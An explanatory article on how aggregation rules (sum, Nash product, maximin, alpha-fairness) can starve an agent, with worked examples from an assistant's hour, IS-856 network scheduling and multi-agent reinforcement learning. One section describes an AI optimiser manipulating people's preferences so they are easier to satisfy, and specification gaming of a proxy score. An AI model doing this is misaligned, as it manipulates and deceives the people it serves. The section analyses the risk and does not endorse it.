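# Degenerate solutions when optimising aggregate satisfaction across multiple agents

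## How a total can be highest when one agent has nothing

Governments, computer networks and AI systems often have to act for several parties who want different things. A common method is to measure how well each party does, combine the measurements into one score, and choose the action with the highest score. Economists call such a score a social welfare function. Its oldest version is the plain total, used in utilitarianism, the moral theory that Jeremy Bentham made widely known in the eighteenth century. A recurring problem is that the action with the highest score can be one that nobody who chose the score would have wanted, such as one that leaves a party with nothing. A system that can influence people may also raise the score by changing what they want instead of providing it, and one that can influence how many people there are may raise it by changing who is included.

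An agent is anything with goals, such as a person, a company, a robot or a program. Satisfaction is a number for how well an outcome meets an agent's goals. For example, *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing (Full Version)* (2025), which studies groups that vote on the paragraphs of a shared text, defines a member's satisfaction as the percentage of the paragraphs she voted on where the result matched her vote. The community's satisfaction is the sum over its members. Economists usually call such numbers "utility", though that word also has a stricter sense. An aggregation rule is a formula that combines several agents' satisfaction levels into one score for the system to maximise. A degenerate solution is an outcome that maximises this score but defeats the purpose of using it. Starvation is the degenerate solution in which an agent receives nothing, or almost nothing, because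 serving that agent would lower the score.

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has adopted the same framework. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the view that a system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and a system serving several people should aggregate their preferences. This view doesn't specify which formula to use for aggregation, and the choice matters even in very small cases.

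### One hour and two people

Suppose an assistant has one hour to divide between two people. The first has many quick errands and would gain 10 units of satisfaction from a full hour of help. The second has one hard problem and would gain 1 unit. If the assistant spends a fraction *x* of the hour on the first person, the first gains 10*x* units and the second gains 1 − *x*.

The total is 10*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 9*x*, which increases with *x* and is therefore highest at *x* = 1. At that point the first person gets the whole hour and the outcome is (10, 0).

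Maximising the average gives the same answer as maximising the total. With two people, the average is half the total, so the split with the highest total also has the highest average. The economist John Harsanyi notes in his encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that maximising the sum and maximising the mean are equivalent whenever the number of individuals is constant. The two can give different answers only when the optimiser's choices change how many people there are.

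The Nash product multiplies the satisfactions instead of adding them. Here the product is 10*x*(1 − *x*). Its slope, 10 − 20*x*, reaches zero at *x* = ½, so each person gets half an hour and the outcome is (5, 0.5).

Maximin maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off agent. Moving time to the less satisfied person raises the minimum, so the best split makes both people equally satisfied. Setting 10*x* = 1 − *x* gives *x* = 1/11. The first person gets about five and a half minutes, the second gets the other fifty-four and a half, and each ends with a satisfaction of 10/11, or about 0.91.

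| Rule | Time for the first person | Satisfaction (first, second) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum or average | 60 minutes | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Nash product | 30 minutes | (5, 0.5) | 5.5 |
| Maximin | about 5.5 minutes | (0.91, 0.91) | 1.82 |

Maximin gives up more than four fifths of the attainable total here to equalise the two people's satisfaction, and it gives most of the hour to the person who gains least from it. The Nash product splits the hour evenly because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, and log(10*x*) is log 10 + log *x*. Since log 10 is a constant, it doesn't affect the choice. The split would still be half and half if the first person gained 1,000 units an hour.

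The outcome (10, 0) is still Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can do better without another doing worse. The same is true of every division of the full hour, so Pareto optimality cannot rule out starvation. *Cardinal Welfarism* (Moulin, 2002) notes that giving all the resources to a single agent is typically Pareto optimal.

A lopsided outcome can also be the right one. Moulin imagines a group of people who share a room and a radio with five stations, each person liking exactly one. A manager who maximises the sum plays the most popular station all the time. Under maximin each station gets a fifth of the time, and under the Nash product each gets time in proportion to its fans. Most readers will probably prefer the Nash product. But if five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, maximising the sum means going to the fullest boat, and Moulin doubts that anyone would hesitate.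 The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so whether (10, 0) is a degenerate solution depends on what the assistant's hour was for. It is the right answer if an employer wanted as much done as possible, but a failure if the two people each paid for half of the assistant.

### When the second person gets nothing

The total is highest when the second person gets nothing because it is a straight line in *x* that slopes upwards, so its highest point is at the end of the range. Each unit of satisfaction the second person loses lowers the total by the same amount, however little they have left. Changing the weights does not favour sharing either. If each unit of the second person's satisfaction counts *w* times, the total is 10*x* + *w*(1 − *x*). The first person gets everything when *w* is below 10, and the second does when *w* is above 10. At exactly 10, every split gives the same total.

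The same geometry holds with many people and many decisions, because a linear objective over a flat-sided set of options always has an optimum at a corner. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for AI models that must choose between pairs of options, assuming that each person's utility is a linear function of a fixed list of features. The welfare effects that some model could produce then form a convex polytope (a polygon generalised to many dimensions), and the model with the highest weighted total sits at one of its corners, ties aside. That model always picks the option with the larger weighted total, however narrow the margin. People who lose on some questions may win on others, so a corner is not bad for everyone who disagrees. But someone who loses on every question ends up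 worse off than if the model had tossed coins.

Real help usually has diminishing returns, so the fiftieth minute does less good than the first. This sometimes protects the second person from getting nothing, but not always. Let *f*(*x*) be the first person's satisfaction from a share *x* of the hour and *g*(1 − *x*) the second person's satisfaction from the rest, both with diminishing returns. Suppose the first person has the whole hour and a small amount of time is moved to the second. The first person loses satisfaction at the rate *f*′(1), the value of the last moment of help, and the second gains it at the rate *g*′(0), the value of the first moment. If *g*′(0) is no larger than *f*′(1), the move does not raise the total. Moving more time doesn't help, because each further moment adds less for the second person and takes more from the first. So the total is highest with the second person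 getting nothing whenever their first minute adds less than the first person's last minute.

The protection from diminishing returns can be weak. Suppose the first person's satisfaction is 12*x* − 2*x*² for a share *x* of the hour, and the second person's is 1.5*y* − 0.5*y*² for a share *y*. Returns now diminish for both, but the full hour is still worth 10 to the first person and 1 to the second. The first person's sixtieth minute adds about 0.134, while the second person's first minute would add about 0.025, so the total is still highest when the first person gets the whole hour and the satisfactions are (10, 0).

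Some satisfaction curves guarantee everyone a share. If satisfaction grows with the square root of time, so that the two people get 10√*x* and √(1 − *x*), the gain from each extra second grows without limit as a person's time approaches zero, so the optimum leaves nobody with exactly zero. But the optimum is *x* = 100/101, which gives the second person about 36 seconds of the hour, still far too little by any ordinary standard.

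In these cases the curve describes the people. A designer can also build a curve into the rule. The Nash product does this with a logarithm, which becomes infinitely steep as an agent's satisfaction approaches zero, so any agent the assistant can help gets some help. Engineers of mobile networks use a family of such curves, called alpha-fairness, that ranges from the plain sum through the Nash product to maximin.

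### Why anyone would add

There is a serious argument for adding up agents' satisfaction, even though the total can be highest when one agent has nothing. Harsanyi (1955) first set it out, as a theorem about choices under risk, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a version that needs almost no mathematics.

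The theorem uses the stricter sense of utility, in which a person's best outcome has utility 1 and their worst has utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is a probability. For example, an outcome has utility 0.7 if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. Expected utility theory sets consistency conditions on preferences among gambles. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions has utilities of this kind, and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

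Harsanyi's assumptions, in the form Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use, are that each individual's evaluations obey expected utility theory, that the overall or moral evaluation does too, and that the moral evaluation respects unanimity, a condition they call Ex-Ante Pareto. Under this condition, a gamble that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. Together, these assumptions imply that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

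The proof for two people takes a few lines. Write V(*a*, *s*) for the moral value of an outcome that has utility *a* for Ann and *s* for Bob, with V(1, 1) = 1 and V(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann *a* and Bob *s* together, and tails gives both of them their worst outcome. In the other, heads gives Ann *a* while Bob gets his worst, and tails gives Bob *s* while Ann gets hers. Ann cannot tell the tosses apart by what they offer her, which is an even chance of *a* or the worst in either case, and the same goes for Bob. Unanimity makes the tosses equally good. Since the value of a toss is the average of its results, ½V(*a*, *s*) = ½V(*a*, 0) + ½V(0, *s*), and so V(*a*, *s*) = V(*a*, 0) + V(0, *s*). By the definition of utility, Ann is indifferent between *a* for sure and a chance *a* of her best outcome, and Bob's situation is the same either way, so V(*a*, 0) is *a*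 times V(1, 0). The same step works for Bob. The result is V(*a*, *s*) = *a* · V(1, 0) + *s* · V(0, 1), a weighted sum. The weights are the moral values of giving one person everything and the other the worst, and the theorem does not fix them. (The proof also takes for granted that one person's outcomes can occur alongside any of the other's.)

The assistant's hour shows how the theorem counts against the rival rules, if the satisfaction numbers are treated as utilities. The assistant could toss a coin and give the winner the whole hour, which gives the two people 5 and 0.5 on average. Or it could work six minutes for each and waste the rest, which gives them 1 and 0.1 for certain. Both people prefer the coin toss. But one of them gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, so the expected Nash product of the toss is 0, compared with 0.1 for the other option. An assistant that maximises the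 expected product therefore works twelve minutes and wastes the rest of the hour. Maximin fails in the same way. The blog post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this argument to AI design. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more. The post argues that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every member of the population.

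The assistant can avoid this problem by averaging each person's satisfaction across the coin toss's two results before multiplying, which gives the toss a score of 2.5. But it then rates the toss above both of its possible results, each of which scores zero, and this violates expected utility theory. A commenter under the post thinks that fairness may require such a preference. In the commenter's example, two agents want to turn the universe into paperclips and staples respectively, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight. A fair lottery leaves both better off than fighting, while either certain outcome leaves one of them worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that philosophers have attacked both premises. Some keep unanimity for certain outcomes but drop it for gambles, and others reject the consistency condition that rules out preferring a lottery to all of its possible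 outcomes. Relaxing unanimity only slightly makes little difference. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) keeps expected utility theory and lets the overall evaluation go against a unanimous preference by at most a small amount ε. The evaluation then stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum.

The more damaging objection, to my mind the reader's as much as any philosopher's, grants the premises and asks what the theorem adds up.

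The theorem's utilities come from people's attitudes to gambles and may not match the well-being or satisfaction that a designer measures. Amartya Sen raised this point, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept it. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, summing well-being ranks (5, 5) and (10, 0) as equal, while summing utility favours (5, 5), because √5 + √5 is about 4.5 and √10 is about 3.2. In the assistant's case, adding the square roots of satisfaction would give the second person 1/11 of the hour instead of nothing. How the theorem treats inequality therefore depends on people's attitudes to risk. On its premises, adding up raw satisfaction is right only if a sure 5 is exactly as good for a person as a coin toss between 10 and nothing, and many people would take the sure 5.

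So Harsanyi gives a strong reason to add up some measure for each person, but a much weaker reason to add up whatever number the system records. Adding also requires a common unit for different people's gains, which is especially difficult to establish when one claimant's preferences outweigh everyone else's.

### When the optimiser can choose what people want

The theorem also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, an assumption that matters more for a powerful system. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns, in a note added after a commenter raised the point, that without this assumption there are incentives to create, destroy and modify people to make the aggregate more favourable.

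If the assistant can choose the second person's goals as well as how to split the hour, the best attainable score cannot fall, because leaving the goals alone is still an option, and it can easily rise. Suppose the second person's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means having everything they want, and the assistant can change their goals so that they are fully satisfied with no help. It then spends the full hour on the first person, and the satisfaction scores are (10, 1). The sum goes from 10 to 11, the Nash product from 2.5 to 10, and the minimum from 0.91 to 1, each the highest value that the two scales allow. The second person receives no help, as under the plain sum, but this no longer lowers the Nash product or the minimum.

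This is goal-fixing, and it has two forms. In one, the optimiser sets an agent's goals to ones that are easy to meet. An assistant could do this to both people, making them content with nothing, then sit idle for the hour and still record (10, 1). In the other form, the optimiser holds one agent's goals fixed and changes the others' to match. If the second person comes to want the first person's errands done, one hour of work satisfies both. This form does serve one agent's original goals, which may make the failure harder to notice, at least for that agent. In the document-writing case, every member would reach 100 per cent satisfaction if they all came to approve exactly the paragraphs that one of them wanted.

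The blog post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* explains why an instruction to "satisfy human preferences" invites this. Read literally, the instruction is a long list of conditionals of the form "maximise this goal if the human agrees to it". The machine does best if the human agrees to the goal that is easiest to score highly on. The post calls a person remade to agree to that goal an engineered fanatic, which corresponds to the first form of goal-fixing. It also describes a yes-man, who agrees to anything the machine suggests. This is closer to the second form, except that the person's goals follow the machine's suggestions instead of another person's wishes.

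In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) worries that a machine might subtly influence a person's surroundings and gradually mould their preferences in directions "that make them easier to satisfy". He adds that human societies already face this problem, since culture and propaganda shape what people want in ways that suit those in power.

The score is what AI researchers call a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. It has been raised by specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective as written without doing what the designer intended. Designers have little choice but to use proxies. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's argument that nobody can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in advance. When the sum gives (10, 0), the satisfaction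 numbers are still accurate. The second person has nothing and the record shows a zero, so a different formula could correct for it. After goal-fixing, the record shows a 1 instead, so there is no zero left for the Nash product or maximin to correct.

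## Mobile networks that would serve only the best connection

Around 2000, engineers of mobile data networks faced the problem of the starved second person in practice, and they dealt with it by changing the formula. The system was IS-856, a third-generation standard for sending data to phones, which Qualcomm called HDR (High Data Rate). A base station sends to one phone at a time, in slots of 1.67 milliseconds. Each phone measures its signal and reports the data rate it could receive at that moment. The rate rises and falls as reflected copies of the radio signal reinforce or cancel one another. A program called the scheduler decides which phone gets the next slot.

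To send as much data as possible in total, the scheduler should always pick the phone that can receive the most at that moment. Viswanath, Tse and Laroia (2002), in *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas*, give this as the policy that maximises the sum of long-term average rates. It works well when all the phones have equally good reception on average, because each phone is sometimes the best one and gets more data than it would from fixed turns. According to the textbook chapter *Multiuser capacity and opportunistic communication*, a cell with 16 such phones has about 2.5 times the capacity of a cell with one, when signal and noise are equally strong on average.

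A phone near the mast may have better reception at its worst than a phone at the edge of the cell has at its best. A scheduler that always serves the best connection would then never give the edge phone a slot. Jorswieck, Sezgin and Zhang, who compare four schedulers, call this one the maximum throughput scheduler and describe it as unfair to users at the cell edge.

Suppose that in each slot the near phone can receive either 1,400 or 600 kilobits per second, with equal chances. The edge phone can receive either 140 or 60, also with equal chances and independently of the near phone. Always serving the phone with the higher rate gives every slot to the near phone, which averages 1,000 while the edge phone gets nothing. If the phones take turns, they average 500 and 50.

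### Serving each phone at its own best

The criterion that the engineers adopted came from research on the control of traffic in communication networks. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, studied schemes in which senders adjust their rates in response to signs of congestion. They showed that the rates are stable about an optimum with a property called proportional fairness. An allocation has this property if no switch to another feasible allocation brings percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. In symbols, if the allocation gives agent *i* the rate *x*ᵢ\*, then every other feasible allocation *x* satisfies

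Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ\*) / *x*ᵢ\* ≤ 0.

In the example of the assistant's hour, the even split gives the two people 5 and 0.5. If the split changes to (10, 0), the first person gains 100 per cent and the second loses 100 per cent, so the changes cancel. The split (9, 0.1) fails the test because, in a move to (5, 0.5), the first person loses 44 per cent and the second gains 400 per cent.

The IS-856 scheduler applies the idea slot by slot. For each phone *k* it keeps a running average *T*ₖ of the rate at which the phone has recently received data. It compares this with *R*ₖ, the rate the phone could receive now, and serves the phone with the largest ratio *R*ₖ/*T*ₖ. It then updates the averages:

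- for the phone it served, the new *T*ₖ is (1 − 1/*t*)*T*ₖ + (1/*t*)*R*ₖ;
- for every other phone, the new *T*ₖ is (1 − 1/*t*)*T*ₖ.

Here *t* is the length of the scheduler's memory in slots. Viswanath and his co-authors use about 1,000 slots, or 1.67 seconds, in their simulations. At that setting, the average of a phone that gets no slots halves roughly every 1.2 seconds, so its ratio doubles, and the phone will eventually get a slot as long as it can receive anything at all.

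With the two phones above, the averages settle at 600 and 60. When the near phone is at its high rate and the edge phone is at its low one, the ratios are about 2.3 and 1, so the near phone gets the slot. In the opposite case, the edge phone gets it. When both rates are high or both are low, the ratios tie and the phones share the slots. Each phone gets half the slots and 20 per cent more data than under fixed turns, because more of its slots come when its rate is high. The total drops from 1,000 to 660.

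The edge phone still gets only a tenth of what the near phone gets. Tse (2001), in the slides *Multiuser Diversity in Wireless Networks*, describes the scheduler as "Resource fair, but not necessarily performance fair". It gives the phones equal time, but they receive data at very different rates.

The benefit of waiting for good moments also depends on knowing when they occur. In the textbook's simulations, total throughput grows with the number of phones when people stand still, and grows faster when they walk. At 30 kilometres an hour it hardly grows at all, because the signal changes in about 2.5 milliseconds and a report takes about 3.3 milliseconds to have an effect.

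### Why the ratio rule maximises a product

The scheduler maximises the Nash product, although it never computes a product or even a logarithm. It does this by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the averages, Σ log *T*ₖ, which is the logarithm of their product.

In each slot, the update multiplies every phone's average by 1 − 1/*t* whichever phone is served, so this doesn't affect the choice. Serving phone *k* then adds *R*ₖ/*t* to its average. With a long memory this addition is small, and adding a small amount *d* to *T* raises log *T* by about *d*/*T*. Serving phone *k* therefore raises the sum of logarithms by about *R*ₖ/(*t* *T*ₖ). Since *t* is the same for all phones, the increase is largest for the phone with the largest *R*ₖ/*T*ₖ.

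So the scheduler gives every slot to the phone that adds most to the sum of logarithms. If the averages converge, a further short argument proves that the scheduler reaches the maximum. Let *T*ₖ\* be the limits of the averages and *K* the number of phones.

1. Give each slot a score, the ratio *R*ₖ/*T*ₖ\* of whichever phone is served. The scheduler picks the largest ratio every time, so no other schedule can have a higher average score.
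2. A schedule with long-run rates *T*ₖ has an average score of Σ *T*ₖ/*T*ₖ\*. For the scheduler itself every term is 1, which makes *K*. Hence Σ *T*ₖ/*T*ₖ\* ≤ *K* for any schedule.
3. Subtracting 1 from each term gives Σ (*T*ₖ − *T*ₖ\*)/*T*ₖ\* ≤ 0, which is the definition of proportional fairness.
4. The logarithm curves downwards, so it never rises above its tangent: log *T*ₖ ≤ log *T*ₖ\* + (*T*ₖ − *T*ₖ\*)/*T*ₖ\*. Adding this up over the phones and using step 3 gives Σ log *T*ₖ ≤ Σ log *T*ₖ\*.

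No schedule has a larger sum of logarithms, so none has a larger product. Viswanath and colleagues state the full theorem, which includes the assumption made here: as the memory grows without limit, the long-term averages exist and maximise the sum of logarithms among all schedulers. In the two-phone example the product is 36,000 under this rule, 25,000 under fixed turns and zero when the near phone gets every slot. (Bargaining theorists measure each party's gain from a fallback outcome, the disagreement point. For a phone, the fallback is simply no data.)

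### One parameter from the sum to maximin

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, placed proportional fairness in a wider family of rules, now known as alpha-fairness. Each rule passes every agent's satisfaction *x* through the same curve and adds up the results. The curve depends on one number, α:

- *f*(*x*) = *x*^(1−α) / (1 − α) when α is not 1;
- *f*(*x*) = log *x* when α = 1.

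*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) extends the family to learning systems and notes that at α = 0 the curve is the straight line *f*(*x*) = *x* and the rule is the plain sum. At α = 1 the rule is the Nash product. Mo and Walrand prove that as α grows without limit, the best allocation approaches the maximin one.

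The slope of the curve, *x*^(−α), is the weight that the rule gives to one more unit for an agent who already has *x*. If one agent has a tenth of another's satisfaction, an extra unit for the first agent counts about 3 times as much as one for the second at α = ½, 10 times as much at α = 1 and 100 times as much at α = 2.

For the assistant's hour, where a share *x* of the time gives the two people 10*x* and 1 − *x*, the optimum is the point at which moving a moment from one person to the other no longer changes the score. That requires 10 · (10*x*)^(−α) = (1 − *x*)^(−α), which rearranges to

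10*x* / (1 − *x*) = 10^(1/α).

The left side is the ratio of the first person's satisfaction to the second's. It is 100 at α = ½, 10 at α = 1, and about 3.2 at α = 2, and approaches 1 as α grows.

| α | Time for the first person | Satisfaction (first, second) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (sum) | 60 minutes | (10, 0) | 10 |
| ½ | about 54.5 minutes | (9.09, 0.09) | 9.18 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 30 minutes | (5, 0.5) | 5.5 |
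| 2 | about 14.4 minutes | (2.40, 0.76) | 3.16 |
| no limit (maximin) | about 5.5 minutes | (0.91, 0.91) | 1.82 |

The total falls with each row of the table. In this example, each unit of satisfaction the second person gains lowers the total by 9 units, and α determines how many units that person gains.

Every rule in the family except the Nash product needs a common unit of satisfaction. The Nash product is unaffected by the scale of each person's satisfaction. The need for a common unit is hardly a problem for a network engineer, because a kilobit is the same on every phone. Satisfaction ratings from different people have no such unit, which gives a designer who collects them a good reason to use the Nash product.

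### What the axioms settle

We can also choose among the rules by writing down conditions that a fair score should meet and checking which rules meet them. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) does this for problems in which several parties each have several aims, such as planning a drone's route when a regulator wants safety and an operator wants low costs. Three of its axioms apply to aggregation rules in general. Pareto monotonicity requires the score to rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses. Symmetry requires the score to stay the same when the parties swap places. Balance preference requires the more even of two outcomes with the same total to score higher.

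The mean doesn't measure how evenly satisfaction is shared, since (10, 0) and (5, 5) have the same average. Zhao and his co-authors show how this can mislead by comparing two sets of candidate solutions on their distance from each party's own ideal trade-offs, where lower is better. One set scores 0.73 for both parties, and the other scores 0.14 for one party and 1.36 for the other. The means are 0.73 and 0.75, so the two sets look almost equally good.

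The minimum fails monotonicity. If the worst-off party stays at 1 while another goes from 5 to 9, the minimum is still 1. With three parties, it can also stay the same when balance improves, because (1, 4, 6) and (1, 5, 5) have the same minimum. Indices that measure only equality do worse on monotonicity. When (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), one party gains and nobody loses, yet Jain's index, a common measure of evenness in networks, goes down.

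The Nash product passes all three tests when every party's utility is positive. It rises when any utility rises, doesn't depend on their order, and, for a fixed total, is larger when the utilities are closer together. But if one phone has no signal, the product is zero whatever the base station does, so maximising it gives no guidance about the other phones. To use the product for them, someone has to decide that the phone without signal doesn't count and leave it out.

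In practice, the choice of score often changes which algorithm comes out best. Setting ties aside, Zhao and colleagues find that the mean and their own score, which builds on the Nash product, favour different algorithms on 16 of 22 benchmark problems. Their score also penalises solutions that some party would refuse, as a fourth axiom requires, so the product may not account for all of the difference.

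These axioms don't single out the Nash product, as Zhao and his co-authors note. Every alpha-fair rule with a positive, finite α satisfies all three for positive utilities, because its curve always rises and bends downwards. That includes α = 0.1, at which the second person gets about 3.6 microseconds of the assistant's hour. The balance axiom compares only outcomes with equal totals, so it doesn't limit how much of one agent's satisfaction a rule may give up for a larger total. A low α therefore prevents starvation in the strict sense, but the second person could not tell the result from starvation.

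A stronger condition picks out α = 1, at least when people pool money for shared projects. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) considers a requirement that when a group all approve the same projects, at least their combined contribution is spent on those projects. Suppose 60 people approve only project A, 40 approve only project B, and everyone pays in the same amount. Maximising the sum gives everything to A. At α = ½, project B gets about 31 per cent, less than its supporters paid in. At α = 2, project A gets about 55 per cent, which is less than its supporters paid in. The Nash product (α = 1) splits the money 60 to 40. The paper cites a theorem that, among rules that add up some function of each person's utility, only the Nash product always meets a requirement of this kind. It also notes that because the Nash product gives more weight to people who seem badly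 served, people can gain by pretending to dislike popular projects that would get funded anyway.

There is no such clear standard for networks. Mo and Walrand describe a network with two links and three connections, where one connection uses both links and the other two use one each. If each link can carry 1 unit, the sum is highest when the long connection gets nothing and the other two get 1 each. The long connection is starved because it takes up capacity on two links, not because its signal is weak. Maximising the Nash product gives it ⅓ and the others ⅔ each. Maximin gives all three ½, but the long connection then uses twice as much capacity as either of the others. Mo and Walrand call it a matter of controversy which allocation is fair, and whoever sets α has to choose between them.

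## Learning agents that share one resource

A base station follows a formula that an engineer wrote, so the formula explains what each phone receives. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns its behaviour by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifting towards those that bring more reward. If one agent ends up with nothing, that outcome may maximise the objective, or training may have failed to find one that scores higher. Changing the aggregation rule can fix a bad objective, but it may not help if the agents failed to learn to optimise the original one.

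### Four agents on a grid

In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang and Lu (2019) put four agents and one resource on a five-by-five grid. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. At each step an agent moves one square or stays put, and it earns a reward of 1 if it is on the resource's square, which holds only one agent at a time. Each agent sees its own square and the eight around it. An agent's satisfaction is the share of steps it spends on the resource, so the four satisfactions add up to the share of steps in which the resource is in use.

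Jiang and Lu trained agents on several objectives, with five runs for each. For some objectives, they tested both four agents that each choose their own moves and a central policy, a single program that receives all the information and moves all four agents. The table gives the averages.

| Objective | Resource in use | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent's own reward | 96% | 0 | 0.88 |
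| Average, central policy | 61% | 0 | 0.53 |
| Average, separate agents | 84% | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Minimum, central policy | 12% | 0 | 0.06 |
| Minimum, separate agents | 47% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Jiang and Lu's method | 90% | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Under the sum or the average, the best outcome is a monopoly. The total is the number of steps on which an agent holds the resource, whichever agent that is. Changeovers waste steps because the holder has to leave before another agent can arrive. If each changeover leaves the resource empty for two steps and the agents take turns of 25 steps, the resource is in use about 93 per cent of the time and each agent gets about 0.23. If one agent holds it throughout, it is in use close to 100 per cent of the time. The sum favours monopoly only slightly, though, because the agents could instead take four long turns, with three changeovers that waste only six steps in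 1,000.

### A bad objective or failed learning

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to score every outcome by the objective the agents were trained on. If another outcome in the table scores higher than the one the agents reached, they did not find the best one.

The agents trained on the minimum fail this test. Their worst-off member got 0.07, while the worst-off agent under Jiang and Lu's method got 0.18, and taking turns of 25 steps would give everyone about 0.23. So maximin ranks these agents' outcome well below others that were available. Under the central policy, the worst-off agent got 0.

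Jiang and Lu's explanation is that the minimum depends on all the agents, which makes it hard for any one of them to improve. An agent that isn't the worst off can change its behaviour completely without changing the reward, so it can't tell whether the change was good. A central policy avoids this but must choose among 625 combinations of moves at every step (five options for each of four agents), and Jiang and Lu blame its poor results on the size of the problem. In another of their tasks, ten agents chase targets, and each catch makes an agent bigger and faster. Agents trained on the minimum caught 18 targets in total, while agents moving at random caught 84.

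The agents trained on the average fail the test too, which makes the zero in the second row weaker evidence against the sum than it looks. The central policy starved an agent and still kept the resource in use only 61 per cent of the time, so the zero did not buy a higher total. The better evidence against the objective is the comparison between the first row and the last. By the sum, 96 per cent with one agent at zero beats 90 per cent with nobody below 0.18, so a designer who judged by the total would choose the first. (The six-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 11 points for the self-interested agents.)

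Jiang and Lu's method, the Fair-Efficient Network, gives each agent a reward of its own to learn from. If *u* is the agent's satisfaction so far and *ū* is the average over all agents, the reward in this task is

*ū* / (0.1 + |*u*/*ū* − 1|).

When the average share is 0.2, an agent exactly at the average receives a reward of 2. An agent with nothing receives about 0.18, and so does an agent with twice the average, which therefore has a reason to give up the resource. The method also splits the learning between a controller and four behaviours. Every 25 steps the controller picks one behaviour. One of the four is trained to seize the resource, and the others are trained to act in varied ways. When Jiang and Lu kept the reward but trained a single behaviour on it, use of the resource fell from 90 to 57 per cent and the worst-off agent's share fell from 0.18 to 0.10. Since the reward was the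 same in both cases, the whole difference came from how the agents learned.

As an objective, this reward fails the monotonicity condition that the Nash product meets. If two agents both have 0.1 and one rises to 0.2 while the other stays at 0.1, both agents' rewards drop from 1 to about 0.35.

Agents can learn from a maximin objective if someone first turns it into a separate task for each agent. Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated vehicles to spread out over a set of destinations. During training, a planner assigned the destinations so that the longest journey was as short as possible, and rewarded each vehicle for approaching its own. Vehicles also rewarded for travelling even distances scored about 21 per cent higher on evenness than vehicles trained on the assignment with the shortest total distance,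 but travelled about 7 per cent further. Evenness alone was a poor measure of success. In one example, vehicles trained on random assignments travelled the most even distances, but one of the three never reached a destination.

### When one agent's shortage holds up the rest

In Jiang and Lu's manufacturing task, unlike on the grid, starving one agent hurts the others. Five agents collect gems of three types, 700 in all, and each agent turns a particular combination of two or three gems into its own part. A finished product needs one part from every agent, so the number of products equals the output of the least productive agent.

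Agents trained to maximise their average reward finished 9 products, although one of them made 71 parts. Only 13 per cent of the gems went into finished products. Agents trained with Jiang and Lu's method finished 48 products and used 82 per cent of the gems.

The sum of rewards is a bad objective here even for a designer who cares only about output, because the number of parts is a poor proxy for the number of products. Each part earns a reward of 1, but three of the agents need two gems per part and the other two need three. If the types turn up equally often, the highest total is 350 parts, all made by the three agents with the cheaper recipes. The other two agents make none, so there are no products. If all five agents make the same number of parts, the total falls to about 290, but these make 58 products.

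The minimum, by contrast, is almost exactly what the designer wants in this task, since it counts products. Even with the right aggregation rule, agents trained on the minimum finished only 20 products, while other agents finished 48 with the same gems.

### Alpha-fairness over a whole run

A scheduler with a running average can correct an imbalance in the next slot. Many tasks need planning further ahead, because an action now changes what is possible later. For these tasks, Ju and colleagues apply the alpha-fair curves to each agent's return, its expected total reward over an episode. In their example, two jobs compete for one machine, and the sum, the Nash product and maximin divide the machine between the jobs in the same way as they divided the assistant's hour.

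Applying the curves to whole returns makes planning harder. Under the sum, a planner can merge all the agents' rewards into one number per step and work backwards from the end, because the best choice for the afternoon doesn't depend on who was served in the morning. This is the principle behind the Bellman equation, on which most reinforcement learning relies. Under the Nash product, the best choice for the afternoon does depend on the morning, since an hour on the machine is worth more to a job that has had none. Ju and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing how often each action should occur in each situation. An agent's return is a linear function of these frequencies and the alpha-fair curves bend downwards, so standard methods of convex optimisation can find the best plan.

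The returns are averages over possible episodes. As with the assistant's coin toss, this means that tossing a coin for the whole day's use of the machine scores as well as alternating every hour. If a day without the machine counts as a failure, the objective has to apply to each day's actual results.

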